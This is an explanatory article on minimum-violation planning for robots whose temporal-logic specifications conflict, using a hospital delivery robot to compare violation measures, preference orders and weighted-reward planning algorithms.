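# Planning under conflicting or unsatisfiable temporal-logic specifications

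## Temporal-logic specifications and the ways they can be impossible to satisfy

A temporal-logic specification is a set of rules about how events may unfold over time, written in a formal language precise enough for a computer to check whether a given course of events obeys them. Engineers use these specifications to state what a robot or other automated agent must achieve or avoid, such as "eventually reach the ward" or "never enter the operating theatre". Planning software then searches for a behaviour that satisfies every rule, but sometimes none exists. Minimum-violation planning is the study of which rules the agent should break in that case, and by how much.

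The subject draws on computer science and decision theory. Linear temporal logic (LTL) comes from computer science. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, and roboticists later adopted it to specify tasks. Decision theory, the study of preference and rational choice, is relevant because an agent that has to break some rule must compare the possible violations, and there is more than one way to compare them.

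Such conflicts arise in everyday situations. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro et al., 2013) gives the example of an autonomous car that must reach its destination, stay in its lane and avoid collisions. When a parked vehicle blocks the lane, the car must briefly violate one of these requirements, and any human driver would know to leave the lane.

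### Traces and the four operators

A hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. Three atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false at a given step, describe it: it is at the ward with its delivery (d), it is in the sterile zone (s), and it is in the quiet corridor (q). A trace is the sequence showing which propositions are true at each step. If the robot takes two steps where none of these is true, crosses one cell of the sterile zone and then reaches the ward, it produces the trace { }, { }, {s}, {d}, {d}, .... LTL traces are infinite, so a robot with nothing left to do repeats its last step.

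An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trace. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build formulas from atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and these temporal operators:

- **X (next).** X φ is true at a step if φ is true at the following step. X d: the robot is at the ward one step from now.
- **U (until).** φ U ψ is true if ψ becomes true at some step, now or later, and φ is true at every step before that. ¬d U b, where b means that a nurse has scanned a badge: no delivery before the scan, and the scan does take place.
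- **F (eventually).** F φ is true if φ is true now or at some later step. F d: the robot delivers sooner or later.
- **G (always).** G φ is true if φ is true now and at every later step. G ¬s: the robot never enters the sterile zone.

The language needs only two temporal operators, X and U. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when its opposite never does. Nesting the operators gives richer rules, such as G F d, which requires deliveries to keep recurring forever, and G (r → F d), which requires a delivery to follow every request r.

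The hospital's specification has three rules:

1. F d: eventually deliver.
2. G ¬s: never enter the sterile zone.
3. G ¬q: never enter the quiet corridor.

### Safety and liveness

Unlike the other two rules, rule 1 cannot be broken at any particular step. However long the robot has gone without delivering, it may still deliver later. By contrast, if the robot enters the sterile zone at step 40, it breaks rule 2 at that step, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation.

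Computer scientists call rules like G ¬s safety properties and rules like F d liveness properties, a distinction that goes back to Leslie Lamport in 1977. Alpern and Schneider made it precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning after which all continuations also break it. A rule is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. That continuation can be any possible sequence of states, even one this particular robot could not produce, so a robot that is trapped and can no longer make d true has still not broken F d after any finite number of steps.

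Many rules combine safety and liveness. The badge rule ¬d U b has a safety part (no delivery before the scan) and a liveness part (the scan takes place). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The distinction affects how a violation can be measured. Steps spent in a forbidden zone can be counted, so one trace can violate G ¬s more severely than another. A trace that violates F d contains no delivery, so there is nothing to count. With a deadline, as in "deliver within thirty steps", the rule becomes a safety rule that fails at a definite moment, and lateness can be measured. Some papers also consider only finite traces. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) uses a finite-trace version of the logic and assumes that the robot always stops eventually, on the ground that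 many applications require it to finish. An undelivered package then counts as a failure when the run ends.

### How a formula becomes a plan

The hospital's map has eleven locations. The robot starts at the pharmacy, where it can wait indefinitely. When it leaves, it goes to junction 1. From there it can take a side door into the quiet corridor, four cells from the ward, or continue to junction 2. From junction 2 it can go through a single cell of the sterile zone directly to the ward, or enter the far end of the quiet corridor, six cells from the ward. All passages are one-way, and the robot cannot stop in them or at the junctions. Once it reaches the ward, it stays there.

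The standard method for finding a plan has three steps.

The first is to turn the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a trace one step at a time. Some of its states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if it can read the whole trace while visiting accepting states infinitely often. For F d two states are enough: "pending", and an accepting state "delivered", which the automaton enters at the first d and never leaves. For G ¬s one accepting state is enough, with a loop that the automaton can follow only when s is false. If s is true, the automaton has no transition to take and rejects the trace immediately. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, showed that this pattern is general, at least for deterministic automata. A missing transition marks the violation of a safety rule, and a visit to an accepting state marks the progress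 that a liveness rule demands. The hospital's three rules together need only the states "pending" and "delivered", with every transition barred when s or q is true. An algorithm can translate any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, although the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula.

Next, the planner combines the automaton with the map to form a product automaton. Each state of the product is a pair of one location and one automaton state, so it records where the robot is and how far it has got with the rules. The hospital's product has 11 × 2 = 22 pairs. A move from one pair to another exists only if the map allows the physical step and the automaton has a transition for the facts that hold there.

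Planning is now a graph search for a lasso, which is a path from the starting pair to an accepting pair, followed by a cycle back to that accepting pair. The robot can repeat this cycle forever. Searching only for lassos is enough, because any product automaton with an accepting path also has an accepting lasso. The usual algorithm, nested depth-first search, takes time proportional to the size of the product in the worst case.

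On the hospital's map, the search starts at the pharmacy with the delivery pending and reaches the two junctions, the sterile cell, and the two corridor entrances, with the delivery still pending at each. No transition leaves the sterile cell or the corridor entrances, because the automaton has none for s or q. The only reachable cycle keeps the robot at the pharmacy with the delivery pending, and "pending" is not an accepting state. The planner therefore finds no lasso and reports failure.

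### Three kinds of impossibility

A planner can fail in this way for quite different reasons.

The formulas may contradict each other. Suppose a second manager, unaware of rule 3, adds the rule F q, which requires the robot to inspect the quiet corridor at some point. No trace can satisfy both G ¬q and F q. This conflict can be detected without the map, because the automaton for the two rules together accepts nothing.

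Rules can also be consistent but impossible to satisfy on a particular map, as the hospital's three original rules are. Plenty of traces satisfy all three, such as { }, { }, {d}, {d} and so on, and a robot in a building with a third route to the ward could produce one. This robot cannot produce any of them, so the automaton accepts some traces but its product with the map has no accepting path.

In the remaining case, a satisfying trace exists on the map, but something outside the robot's control can prevent it. For example, the hospital might open a third passage to the ward, with a door that visitors sometimes hold shut. The robot can obey every rule if the door is open, but not if visitors hold it shut forever. It therefore has no strategy, meaning a way of choosing its steps in response to what it observes, that works whatever the visitors do. But if the designers assume that the door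 opens again and again, and that the robot can wait beside it and pass whenever it is open, then the robot has a strategy for obeying every rule under those assumptions.

Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, draw the distinction slightly differently. They call a specification unsatisfiable if the robot must fail in every environment and unrealizable if at least one permitted environment can make it fail. Their "unsatisfiable" therefore covers both contradictory formulas and maps that make the task impossible. One of their examples is an order to patrol a workspace whose parts are not connected. In their example of an unrealizable task, a robot in a hallway must keep its camera on, stay out of one region whenever it senses a person, and visit a goal beyond that region. If the person sensor never switches off, the robot can wander forever among the rooms on the near side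 without breaking a prohibition or reaching the goal. They call this livelock. In deadlock, the robot has no permitted move at all. On the hospital's map, a robot that waits at the pharmacy is in livelock, and one that has reached junction 2 is in deadlock.

Raman and Kress-Gazit wanted software that would leave the camera rule out of its explanation, because that rule has nothing to do with the failure in the hallway. They define a minimal core as a part of the specification that the robot cannot achieve, although it could achieve any smaller part of it. In the hospital, the core consists of rules 1, 2 and 3. Dropping any one of them resolves the conflict, since the robot can wait without rule 1, cross the sterile zone without rule 2, or use the corridor without rule 3.

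### What a report of failure leaves open

Failure is informative as far as it goes. For a search of this kind it amounts to a proof: Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018), in *Synthesis for Robots*, describe the output of formal synthesis as either a controller that is correct by construction or a proof that the task cannot be done. (The proof concerns the model. A map that omits a usable door can make an achievable task look impossible, and some faster planning methods do not search exhaustively, so their failures prove less.)

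The standard planner treats a specification as either satisfied or violated, so it cannot compare plans that fail. In one example from Tumova and colleagues, a robot must stay within wifi range at all times, and a route that leaves the range "for a little while" fails just as a route that never enters it does. The product automaton has no edge for a step that breaks a safety rule, so the search cannot follow a forbidden route to find out how long the violation would last. The search also rejects endless waiting, as it does every other path that never reaches acceptance.

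In the hospital the options are not much alike:

| Option | What the robot does | Rule 1: deliver | Rule 2: sterile zone | Rule 3: quiet corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Waits at the pharmacy for ever | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Delivers by way of junction 2 and the sterile zone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Delivers through the corridor from junction 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D | Delivers through the corridor from junction 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

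Each row gives a violation vector, (1,0,0) for A, (0,1,0) for B, (0,0,4) for C and (0,0,6) for D, and lower numbers are better. The entry for rule 1 is 1 if the robot never delivers and 0 if it does. The other two entries count steps in the forbidden place, though the hospital could have picked other measures of violation.

### Complete orders, partial orders and the difference between a tie and a gap

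Choosing among the four options requires comparing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines the usual vocabulary from a single relation, "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers one option to another if the first is at least as good as the second and the reverse does not hold. The agent is indifferent between two options if each is at least as good as the other, and the options are incomparable if neither is.

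Preferences are complete if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other, so no two options are incomparable. They are transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. A preorder is a transitive relation in which every option is at least as good as itself. Mathematicians reserve "partial order" for a preorder with no ties between distinct options, but Rahmani and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a preorder that may have both ties and incomparable options.

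If the hospital counts one option as at least as good as another only when it does no worse on each of the three rules, then C is strictly better than D, because it has the same record on rules 1 and 2 and spends two fewer steps in the corridor. No other pair can be ranked. B does better than C on the corridor but worse on the sterile zone, for example, and the remaining pairs are split in similar ways. If the hospital instead adds up the three entries, the totals are 1 for A and B, 4 for C and 6 for D, so every pair can be compared, and A and B tie.

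B and D are incomparable rather than tied, although the hospital prefers neither to the other. If the hospital were indifferent between them, C would have to be strictly better than B by transitivity, because C is strictly better than D. But the hospital does not rank C above B.

Philosophers reason in the same way about human choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and finds neither career better. If the careers were exactly equal in value, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. A small change breaks a tie, but it can leave incomparable options incomparable. A and B tie when the hospital adds up the entries, so a sterile zone one cell longer would make A better. If the hospital compares rule by rule instead,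 A and B stay incomparable however long the sterile zone is.

Planning software has to treat indifference and incomparability differently. An agent that is indifferent between two goals may pursue either, so the two can be combined into the single goal "one or the other". *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2022) therefore assumes that no two goals on its list are tied. Incomparable goals cannot be combined this way, because each may have a different relation to a third goal, as B and C do to D.

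Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a person is indifferent between two options or has no ranking of them. If a hospital manager sends the robot through the sterile zone once, the choice is consistent with a strict preference for B over C, indifference between them, or no ranking. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), which studies the problem in laboratory experiments, calls separating these parts of a person's preferences "challenging".

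A specification might leave options unranked for several reasons. Rahmani and colleagues mention decisions made under time pressure with limited information, and options that have no common basis for comparison. In their example, a man named Bob has a robot bee with a limited battery to pollinate his garden. He likes it best if the bee visits the tulips first and then some other flower, and least if it visits only daisies, only orchids or nothing. He places two outcomes in between, visiting only tulips and visiting two kinds of flower without starting with the tulips, but does not rank either above the other.

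The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts such gaps by whether and how they could be resolved. Some have exactly one resolution, which the agent would find with more knowledge or reflection. For example, the hospital may never have looked up how often a robot in the sterile zone leads to an infection. Others could be resolved in more than one way, and nothing yet determines which. Some may have no resolution, because the competing considerations, such as infection risk and the sleep of patients along the corridor, cannot be measured on a common scale.

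## Measuring how badly a rule is broken

In the hospital's violation vectors, the entries for the sterile zone and the corridor are step counts, but the entry for the delivery is only 0 or 1. A violation measure is a function that computes such numbers from a trace and a rule. Its value is zero if the trace satisfies the rule and is larger the further the trace falls short. Researchers have proposed several measures, which give different results for the hospital's four options.

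### Yes or no

The simplest measure gives 0 for a satisfied rule and 1 for a broken one. Waiting at the pharmacy (A) then scores (1,0,0), the sterile route (B) scores (0,1,0), and both corridor routes (C and D) score (0,0,1). The measure works for every LTL formula. *Algorithms for minimum-violation planning with formal specifications* (Reyes Castro, Tůmová and colleagues, 2014) describes a planner that needs only this measure, because it collects a reward for each rule it satisfies.

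The problem is that C and D tie, even though D keeps the robot in the corridor for two more steps. Once a plan contains one step in the corridor, further steps there don't worsen its score. If the corridor had a loop, the robot could circle past the patients' doors all night before delivering and still score (0,0,1).

### Counting the steps to delete

In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tumova, Hall and colleagues (2013) considered a robot that cannot reach its goal without breaking rules. They wanted it to break only the least important ones, and for the shortest time. Their main example is again a self-driving car. They minimise the level of unsafety, which is the least time one would have to cut from a trace for the rest to obey the rule.

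Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, write it as follows, for a finite trace w and a rule φ with weight ϖ:

λ(w, φ) = the minimum of ϖ · Σ dᵢ (summed over i in I), over every set of steps I whose deletion leaves a trace that satisfies φ

Here dᵢ is the duration of step i. If the weight is 1 and every step lasts one unit of time, λ is the number of deleted steps. Route C's trace, up to its arrival at the ward, is { }, { }, {q}, {q}, {q}, {q}, {d}. Deleting the four q steps leaves { }, { }, {d}, which satisfies G ¬q. Deleting fewer steps would not satisfy it, so C scores 4 on the corridor rule. D scores 6 on the same rule, and B scores 1 on the sterile-zone rule.

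When a trace can be repaired in more than one way, the level of unsafety measures the smallest repair, which may have little to do with how long the harm lasted. Suppose the hospital also forbids the robot to enter the corridor after it has been in the sterile zone, G (s → G ¬q). A robot that spends one step in the sterile zone and then six in the corridor scores 1, because deleting the sterile step is enough to repair the trace. It would still score 1 after sixty steps in the corridor.

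To find the best route, the planner needs a product automaton that includes the forbidden steps. The algorithm adds the missing edges and puts a price on them:

1. Take each rule's automaton and add transitions for the steps it would reject. The original transitions cost 0 and the added ones cost the rule's weight. For G ¬q this means one extra loop, which the automaton follows when q is true, at a cost of 1.
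2. Combine the automata into a single one. Each of its transitions carries a list of costs, with one entry for each priority class, and the costs of rules in the same class add up.
3. Form the product with the map, multiplying each cost by the time that the physical step takes.
4. Search the product for the cheapest path to the goal.

If some route obeys every rule, its cost is zero and the search finds it. In the hospital example, the search can now follow all three delivery routes to the end, but choosing between B and C requires deciding how the two rules compare.

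### A car in continuous space

Because a car moves continuously rather than from cell to cell, Reyes Castro and colleagues build the map as a graph during the search. Their algorithm, MVRRT*, draws a random position and heading and looks for nearby points already in the graph. It connects two points wherever the car could drive from one to the other. It then finds the best route to the new point, comparing levels of unsafety first and travel times second, and checks whether going through the new point improves the routes to its neighbours. The authors prove that the route converges to the best possible route with probability one as the number of samples grows.

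In their simulations, the planner produced a usable route early and then improved it. In one scenario, the level of unsafety fell from 28.3 after 60 seconds of computing to 1.6 after 120 seconds. The improved route was also much longer, because the planner always picks the route with the smaller violation, however much extra driving it requires. The team also ran the algorithm on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore. Travelling at about 10 kilometres per hour, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car and then returned to its own lane.

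### Why duration works for prohibitions and fails for deliveries

Deleting steps from a finite trace can always make it satisfy a safety rule that it breaks. A finite trace breaks such a rule by containing something forbidden, and an empty trace contains nothing, so deleting every step is certain to work. Reyes Castro and colleagues explicitly assume that the empty trace satisfies every safety rule.

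The same operation does not work for F d, because Route A's trace is { }, { }, { }, ..., and deletion cannot add a d to it. Extending the convention about empty traces to this rule would not help, because the only repair would then be to delete the whole trace, and the violation would equal the time spent waiting. A robot that switched itself off after ten steps would score better than one that waited for an hour, although neither delivered anything.

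Reyes Castro and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every candidate route to reach the goal and assuming that at least one does. In the hospital, this would rule out A before any comparison. The hospital can therefore use the level of unsafety to choose among B, C and D, but not to decide whether a delivery is worth breaking a rule for.

Duration also gives odd results for rules about changes. Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems*, consider a rule of the form "if p₀ holds now, it must hold at the next step", which could forbid a car from leaving its lane. Suppose the car drives in its lane for 50 seconds, then switches and drives in the other lane for 3 seconds. Deleting the last 3 seconds repairs the trace, so the level of unsafety is 3. If the car stays in the other lane for 40 seconds, the level is 40, even though it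 has changed lanes only once.

They therefore replace deletion with two separate charges. A state that breaks the rule whatever comes next costs the time spent in it, and a forbidden transition between two otherwise acceptable states costs a flat 1. With this definition a planner can minimise the number of lane changes. (Reyes Castro and colleagues had already made an exception of this sort in their experiments, where crossing a centre line incurred its cost once per crossing.)

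### Distance from the boundary

A measure based only on duration treats one step at the edge of the sterile zone the same as one step beside the operating table. To tell them apart, it must include how far inside the zone the robot went. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides this by replacing true-or-false propositions with measured quantities, such as distance or speed, that vary continuously over time. Its basic statements have the form μ ≥ 0, where μ might be the robot's distance from an obstacle minus the required distance. Its operators can also have a time window, as in "eventually, within thirty seconds".

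The robustness of an STL formula is its signed distance from the boundary between satisfaction and violation: positive if the trace satisfies the formula with room to spare, negative if the trace violates it. Fainekos and Pappas developed the idea for continuous signals in 2009, and Donzé and Maler extended it in 2010. Tumova and colleagues give these rules for calculating it:

- The robustness of μ ≥ 0 is the value of μ at that moment.
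- The robustness of ¬φ is minus the robustness of φ.
- The robustness of φ ∧ ψ is the smaller of the two values.
- The robustness of G φ is the minimum of φ's robustness over time.
- The robustness of F φ is the maximum of φ's robustness over time.

In the hospital example, suppose the corridor is 2 metres wide, the sterile cell is 4 metres square, and the robot drives through the middle of each. Delivery means coming within 1 metre of a drop-off point on the ward that is 41 metres from the pharmacy. Routes C and D both have a robustness of −1 on the corridor rule, because the robot is never more than 1 metre from the nearest edge while it is in the corridor. Route B has −2 on the sterile-zone rule. Route A has −40 on the delivery rule, because the robot never gets closer than 40 metres to the delivery area. The minimum over all three rules is −40 for A, −2 for B, and −1 for both C and D.

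Unlike duration, robustness has a meaningful value for a missed delivery. A robot that breaks down 3 metres short of the ward scores better than one that never leaves the pharmacy. That ranking is debatable, because the patient has no medicine in either case.

Robustness also ties C with D again, because G takes the minimum over time and so keeps only the worst moment. In Tumova and colleagues' example of the robot that leaves wifi range, the robustness depends on the point of the path furthest from the router. A robot that touched that point for a second and one that stood there for an hour would score the same. (There is a separate notion of temporal robustness, which concerns delays and early arrivals.)

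Planners can maximise robustness, though its minimum and maximum operations make the optimisation awkward. Tumova and colleagues describe two approaches. The first encodes the choices as integer variables. It can find the best plan overall when the dynamics and constraints are linear or convex, but it becomes slow as formulas and trajectories get longer. The second replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, which is faster but may produce a plan that is better only than similar plans.

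### Grades that come from the formula

All the measures above except yes or no depend on numbers that someone supplies, such as durations, weights or distances. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, set out to grade violations using nothing but the formula. Their logic, robust LTL, gives a formula one of five truth values. For a rule G p, the value is a string of four digits that record whether G p, F G p, G F p and F p are true. Each of these formulas implies the next, so only five strings are possible. For the corridor rule, where p is ¬q, they mean the following:

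| Value | Strongest formula that holds | Where the robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | G ¬q (always) | Never in the corridor |
| 0111 | F G ¬q (eventually always) | In the corridor for a finite number of steps |
| 0011 | G F ¬q (infinitely often) | In and out of the corridor forever |
| 0001 | F ¬q (at least once) | Outside the corridor for only a finite number of steps |
| 0000 | None (never) | In the corridor at every step |

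Tabuada and Neider justify the five cases in the table with a counting argument. If a formula uses only F and G, and its truth depends on how often p holds rather than on the order of events, it can distinguish no failures from some failures, and finitely many from infinitely many, but not one failure from ten. This leaves only those five cases. *Being correct is not enough* (2021), a later paper on the logic, relates them to an established classification of temporal properties.

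Robust LTL is meant to keep a system from behaving arbitrarily when its environment violates an assumption. Suppose the hospital asks the robot to stay out of the corridor on the assumption that visitors never hold the third passage shut. In ordinary LTL, if they hold it shut even once, the assumption is false, so the implication is true and the robot may stay in the corridor forever. In robust LTL, the implication is fully true only if the guarantee has at least as high a truth value as the assumption. If visitors hold the passage shut at only finitely many time steps, the robot may be in the corridor at only finitely many time steps.

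The five values are coarse for choosing among the hospital's routes. B, C and D each get 0111 because each breaks one prohibition for a finite number of steps. A route with a million steps in the corridor would get the same value. A gets 0000, because F p can only be 1111 or 0000. So robust LTL ranks every delivery route above waiting, though nobody at the hospital decided that a missed delivery was worse than a breach of the sterile zone. A recurring task allows a third value. G F d gets 1111 if deliveries continue forever, 0001 if they happen but eventually stop, and 0000 if there are none.

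The value of φ ∧ ψ is again the smaller of the two values. Tabuada and Neider argue that if each of two rules is broken only briefly, the pair is broken only briefly too, and should get 0111. The drawback is that a robot that crosses both the sterile zone and the corridor scores no worse than one that crosses only the corridor. They acknowledge that counting broken rules would require a different definition of "and".

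Measuring violations more precisely requires additional input. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) combines robust LTL with Prompt-LTL, in which the truth of a formula depends on a numerical bound as well as on the trace. In their work on formal reasoning about quality, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman let designers give each atomic proposition a value between 0 and 1. Tabuada and Neider object that this makes the grade depend on the designer's numbers, and that taking the minimum is only one of several ways to combine those numbers.

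### Units and exchange rates

Under the four measures the hospital's options come out like this:

| Measure | A (wait) | B (sterile zone) | C (short corridor) | D (long corridor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, by rule | (1,0,0) | (0,1,0) | (0,0,1) | (0,0,1) |
| Steps to delete | No usable value | 1, rule 2 | 4, rule 3 | 6, rule 3 |
| STL robustness, all rules | −40 m | −2 m | −1 m | −1 m |
| Robust LTL, all rules | 0000 | 0111 | 0111 | 0111 |

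The deletion measure is the only one that separates C from D and the only one that fails on A. A hospital might reasonably use different measures for different rules, as the original violation vectors do, and add up the results. But adding them fixes how much violation of one rule counts as equal to a given violation of another.

When the hospital added up violations in steps, A and B tied at 1. If it records seconds instead, and each step takes five seconds, the totals for A to D become 1, 5, 20 and 30. Waiting at the pharmacy is then the only best option, although only the units have changed. Multiplying one rule's measure by five has the same effect on the sum as making that rule five times as important, so a sum "without weights" still has weights, and they depend on the choice of units.

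Real traffic rules raise the same problem. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two from Singapore: a car must leave a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and it must not cross a solid double white line. A car that meets a badly parked vehicle may have to break one of these rules, for example by passing 0.4 metres too close or by spending six seconds over the line. Adding metres to seconds makes a metre of missing gap exactly as bad as a second over the line, and measuring the gap in centimetres instead would give it a hundred times more weight.

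The simulations by Reyes Castro and colleagues set an explicit trade-off between two violations. Crossing a dotted centre line adds a penalty of 10, and driving in the wrong direction adds 1 per unit of time. The car had to pass two obstacles in its lane. Without the crossing penalty, it returned to its own lane between them. With the penalty, that route scored 87.4, so the car stayed in the wrong lane between the obstacles, which gave a lower score of 84.1. The scores differ by only 3.3, and the route that returns to the lane crosses the line more often, so the car would have taken it if the crossing penalty had been 6.

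Taking the minimum, as robustness does, does not make violations in different units comparable. Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026), in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, give the example of a robot that must stay at least 2,000 millimetres from a wall and keep the temperature at 18 degrees or more. A robustness of −20 could mean that the robot is two centimetres too close to the wall or that the room is 20 degrees too cold. They add that the same deviation can matter more in some places than in others. In a narrow passage with a margin of 50 centimetres, being 10 centimetres off course may be fine while 40 is dangerous, but in a wide corridor 40 may be normal.

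Their alternative is a logic whose basic elements are "fuzzy paths". A fuzzy path specifies a desired position at each moment and a spread, which is small where precision matters and large where it doesn't. Designers can set both by hand or calculate them from recordings of how people move through the same space. This handles the narrow passage and removes the need to rescale millimetres against degrees by hand. The spreads still set an exchange rate, however, because halving the spread for temperature makes the same drop in temperature count for more.

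The rule-by-rule comparison needs no exchange rate between violations of different rules. Changing a rule's units multiplies every option's value for that rule by the same factor, so C still ranks above D, and neither B nor C ranks above the other, whether the hospital counts steps, seconds or minutes.

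## Weighted rules: finding the plan that satisfies the most valuable set

Comparing violations rule by rule leaves the hospital unable to choose between the sterile zone and the corridor. If it is willing to set exchange rates between the rules, it can always reach a decision. Tůmová and colleagues do this by attaching a reward to each formula, a whole number that a plan earns if its trace satisfies the formula. The reward of a trace τ is the sum

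Rew(τ) = Σ rew(φᵢ), over all formulas φᵢ that τ satisfies

and the planner looks for a trace with the largest sum.

Suppose the hospital gives 4 points for the delivery, 2 for staying out of the sterile zone and 1 for staying out of the corridor. Waiting at the pharmacy (A) earns 2 + 1 = 3, the sterile route (B) earns 4 + 1 = 5, and both corridor routes (C and D) earn 4 + 2 = 6. The robot therefore goes through the corridor. (These rewards are powers of two, so each rule outweighs all the later ones together and the sum imitates a strict order of priority.)

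### One search in place of 2ⁿ

The obvious way to find the best trace is to run the standard planner on every subset of the rules and keep the most valuable subset that works. With n rules this can take 2ⁿ runs, which is eight for the hospital's three rules but more than a million for twenty. Tůmová and colleagues replace these runs with a single search of a larger automaton.

They first make sure that no rule's automaton can get stuck. To the automaton for G ¬q, for example, they add a non-accepting state, "broken", which it enters when q is true and never leaves. The robot can now carry on after a violation, and the automaton keeps a record of it. All the automata then run side by side, together with a counter that is always in one of n + 1 layers: a home layer, or a layer belonging to one of the rules. The counter moves as follows:

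1. From the home layer, it can stay where it is and earn nothing, or enter any rule's layer and earn that rule's reward.
2. It can leave a rule's layer only when that rule's automaton is in an accepting state. (Some automata have several sets of accepting states, and the counter then waits for each set in turn.)
3. When it leaves, it can enter the layer of a rule further down the list and earn that reward, or go home and earn nothing.

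Only the home-layer states of the combined automaton are accepting, so an accepted run must return to the home layer infinitely often. If the robot repeats the same round forever, the automaton for every rule on the round keeps returning to accepting states, so the trace satisfies all of those rules. A round can't count a rule twice, because the counter only moves down the list until it returns to the home layer.

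On route C, once the robot reaches the ward, the delivery automaton is in "delivered", the sterile-zone automaton is still accepting, and the corridor automaton is in "broken". While the robot stands still, the counter can move from home to the delivery layer for 4 points, then to the sterile-zone layer for 2 points, then back home, and repeat this forever. Entering the corridor layer adds 1 more point, but the counter can never leave that layer, so the run is not accepted. The best round is therefore worth 6 points.

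The search itself adapts nested depth-first search. An outer search explores the product of the map and the combined automaton. Each time it backtracks from an accepting state, it starts an inner search for the most valuable cycle through that state:

1. The inner search works through the layers in order, recording the largest total reward with which it can reach each state.
2. It sorts the home-layer states that it has reached from the highest total to the lowest.
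3. It takes the first one from which a path leads back to the start of the cycle. This return path need not earn anything, because the counter can stay in the home layer.

Inner searches skip states that earlier inner searches visited. Tůmová and colleagues prove that for any cycle missed this way, there is another at least as valuable through a state the planner has already examined, so skipping these states is safe.

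The running time is O(|P| log |P|), where |P| is the size of the product. The logarithm comes from the sorting, which ordinary nested depth-first search doesn't need. The method avoids the repeated runs, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the total length of the formulas, because |P| can.

How much the layered automaton saves depends on the rules. Tůmová and colleagues note that it helps most when the rules' automata already have a transition for every input, as the one for F d does. Ten rules like F d have two states each, so the layered automaton has at most 2¹⁰ × 11 = 11,264 states, while the separate automata for all the subsets have 393,660 in total under the standard construction. For ten prohibitions, the separate automata have only 5,120 states in total, because a prohibition that the robot must obey needs just one state. The layered automaton also needs the "broken"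 states, so it can again reach 11,264.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) applies sums of this kind to finite traces in an environment that may work against the robot. It counts value either for the rules the robot can guarantee in advance or for the rules it actually satisfies. Suppose a robot has five rooms to visit, each worth 1. One path is certain to lead to Room 1. On the other, the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. If only guaranteed rooms count, the first path is worth 1 and the second is worth nothing, because no particular room on it is certain. If visited rooms count, the second path is worth 2. The paper's algorithm for finding the best set of guarantees may have to try all 2ⁿ subsets of the n rules, while its algorithm for rules actually satisfied takes time proportional to the size of the product.

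### A rescue mission

Tůmová and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated military rescue. Seven enemy targets guard three captured units. Two aircraft can attack the targets, and a ground vehicle can then collect the units and bring them to base. Three of the targets can be destroyed only if an aircraft sacrifices itself:

| Captured unit | Targets to destroy first | Aircraft sacrificed |
|---|---|---|
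| F1 | T1, T4 | 1 |
| F2 | T2, T6, T7 | 2 |
| F3 | T2, T3 | 0 |

Each rescued unit earns 10 points and each vehicle that returns safely earns 1. The planner also earns 10 points for not picking up F3 before the other two units. No plan can satisfy everything, because rescuing both F1 and F2 would mean sacrificing three aircraft and there are only two.

The planner's solution rescues F1 and F3. One aircraft destroys T1 and T3 and is then lost destroying T4, while the other destroys T5 and T2. The ground vehicle then picks up F1 and then F3, and the two surviving vehicles return to base. Rescuing F2 and F3 instead would mean losing both aircraft and scoring one point less.

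The reported reward is 32: 20 for the two units, 2 for the vehicles and 10 for the ordering requirement. But the published list splits the ordering requirement into two formulas, one for F1 and one for F2, with a reward of 10 given for the pair. The F2 formula forbids the ground vehicle from going to F2 after picking up F3. The plan satisfies it because the vehicle never goes to F2, so if each formula earns 10, the total should be 42. If the requirement is read in plain English, the plan violates the F2 part by picking up F3 before F2, and 32 is right. The best plan is the same on both readings, but the example shows how easily a formula can reward something its designers did not intend. The paper gives no running times, so the test supports the method's correctness but not its speed.

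### Charging by the step

Because each reward is all or nothing, C and D tie at 6 points, and the planner returns whichever it finds first. The hospital can separate them by charging for the size of each violation. Suppose it sets a cost of 20 for failing to deliver, 5 for each step in the sterile zone and 2 for each step in the corridor:

| Option | Reward (higher is better) | Cost (lower is better) |
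|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 3 | 20 |
| B: sterile zone, 1 step | 5 | 5 |
| C: corridor, 4 steps | 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| D: corridor, 6 steps | 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |

The best choice changes from C to B. A step in the sterile zone is still worse than a step in the corridor, but the penalties for corridor steps now add up. The robot takes the sterile route whenever one sterile step has a smaller penalty than four corridor steps. Any penalty above 5 for a missed delivery gives the same result.

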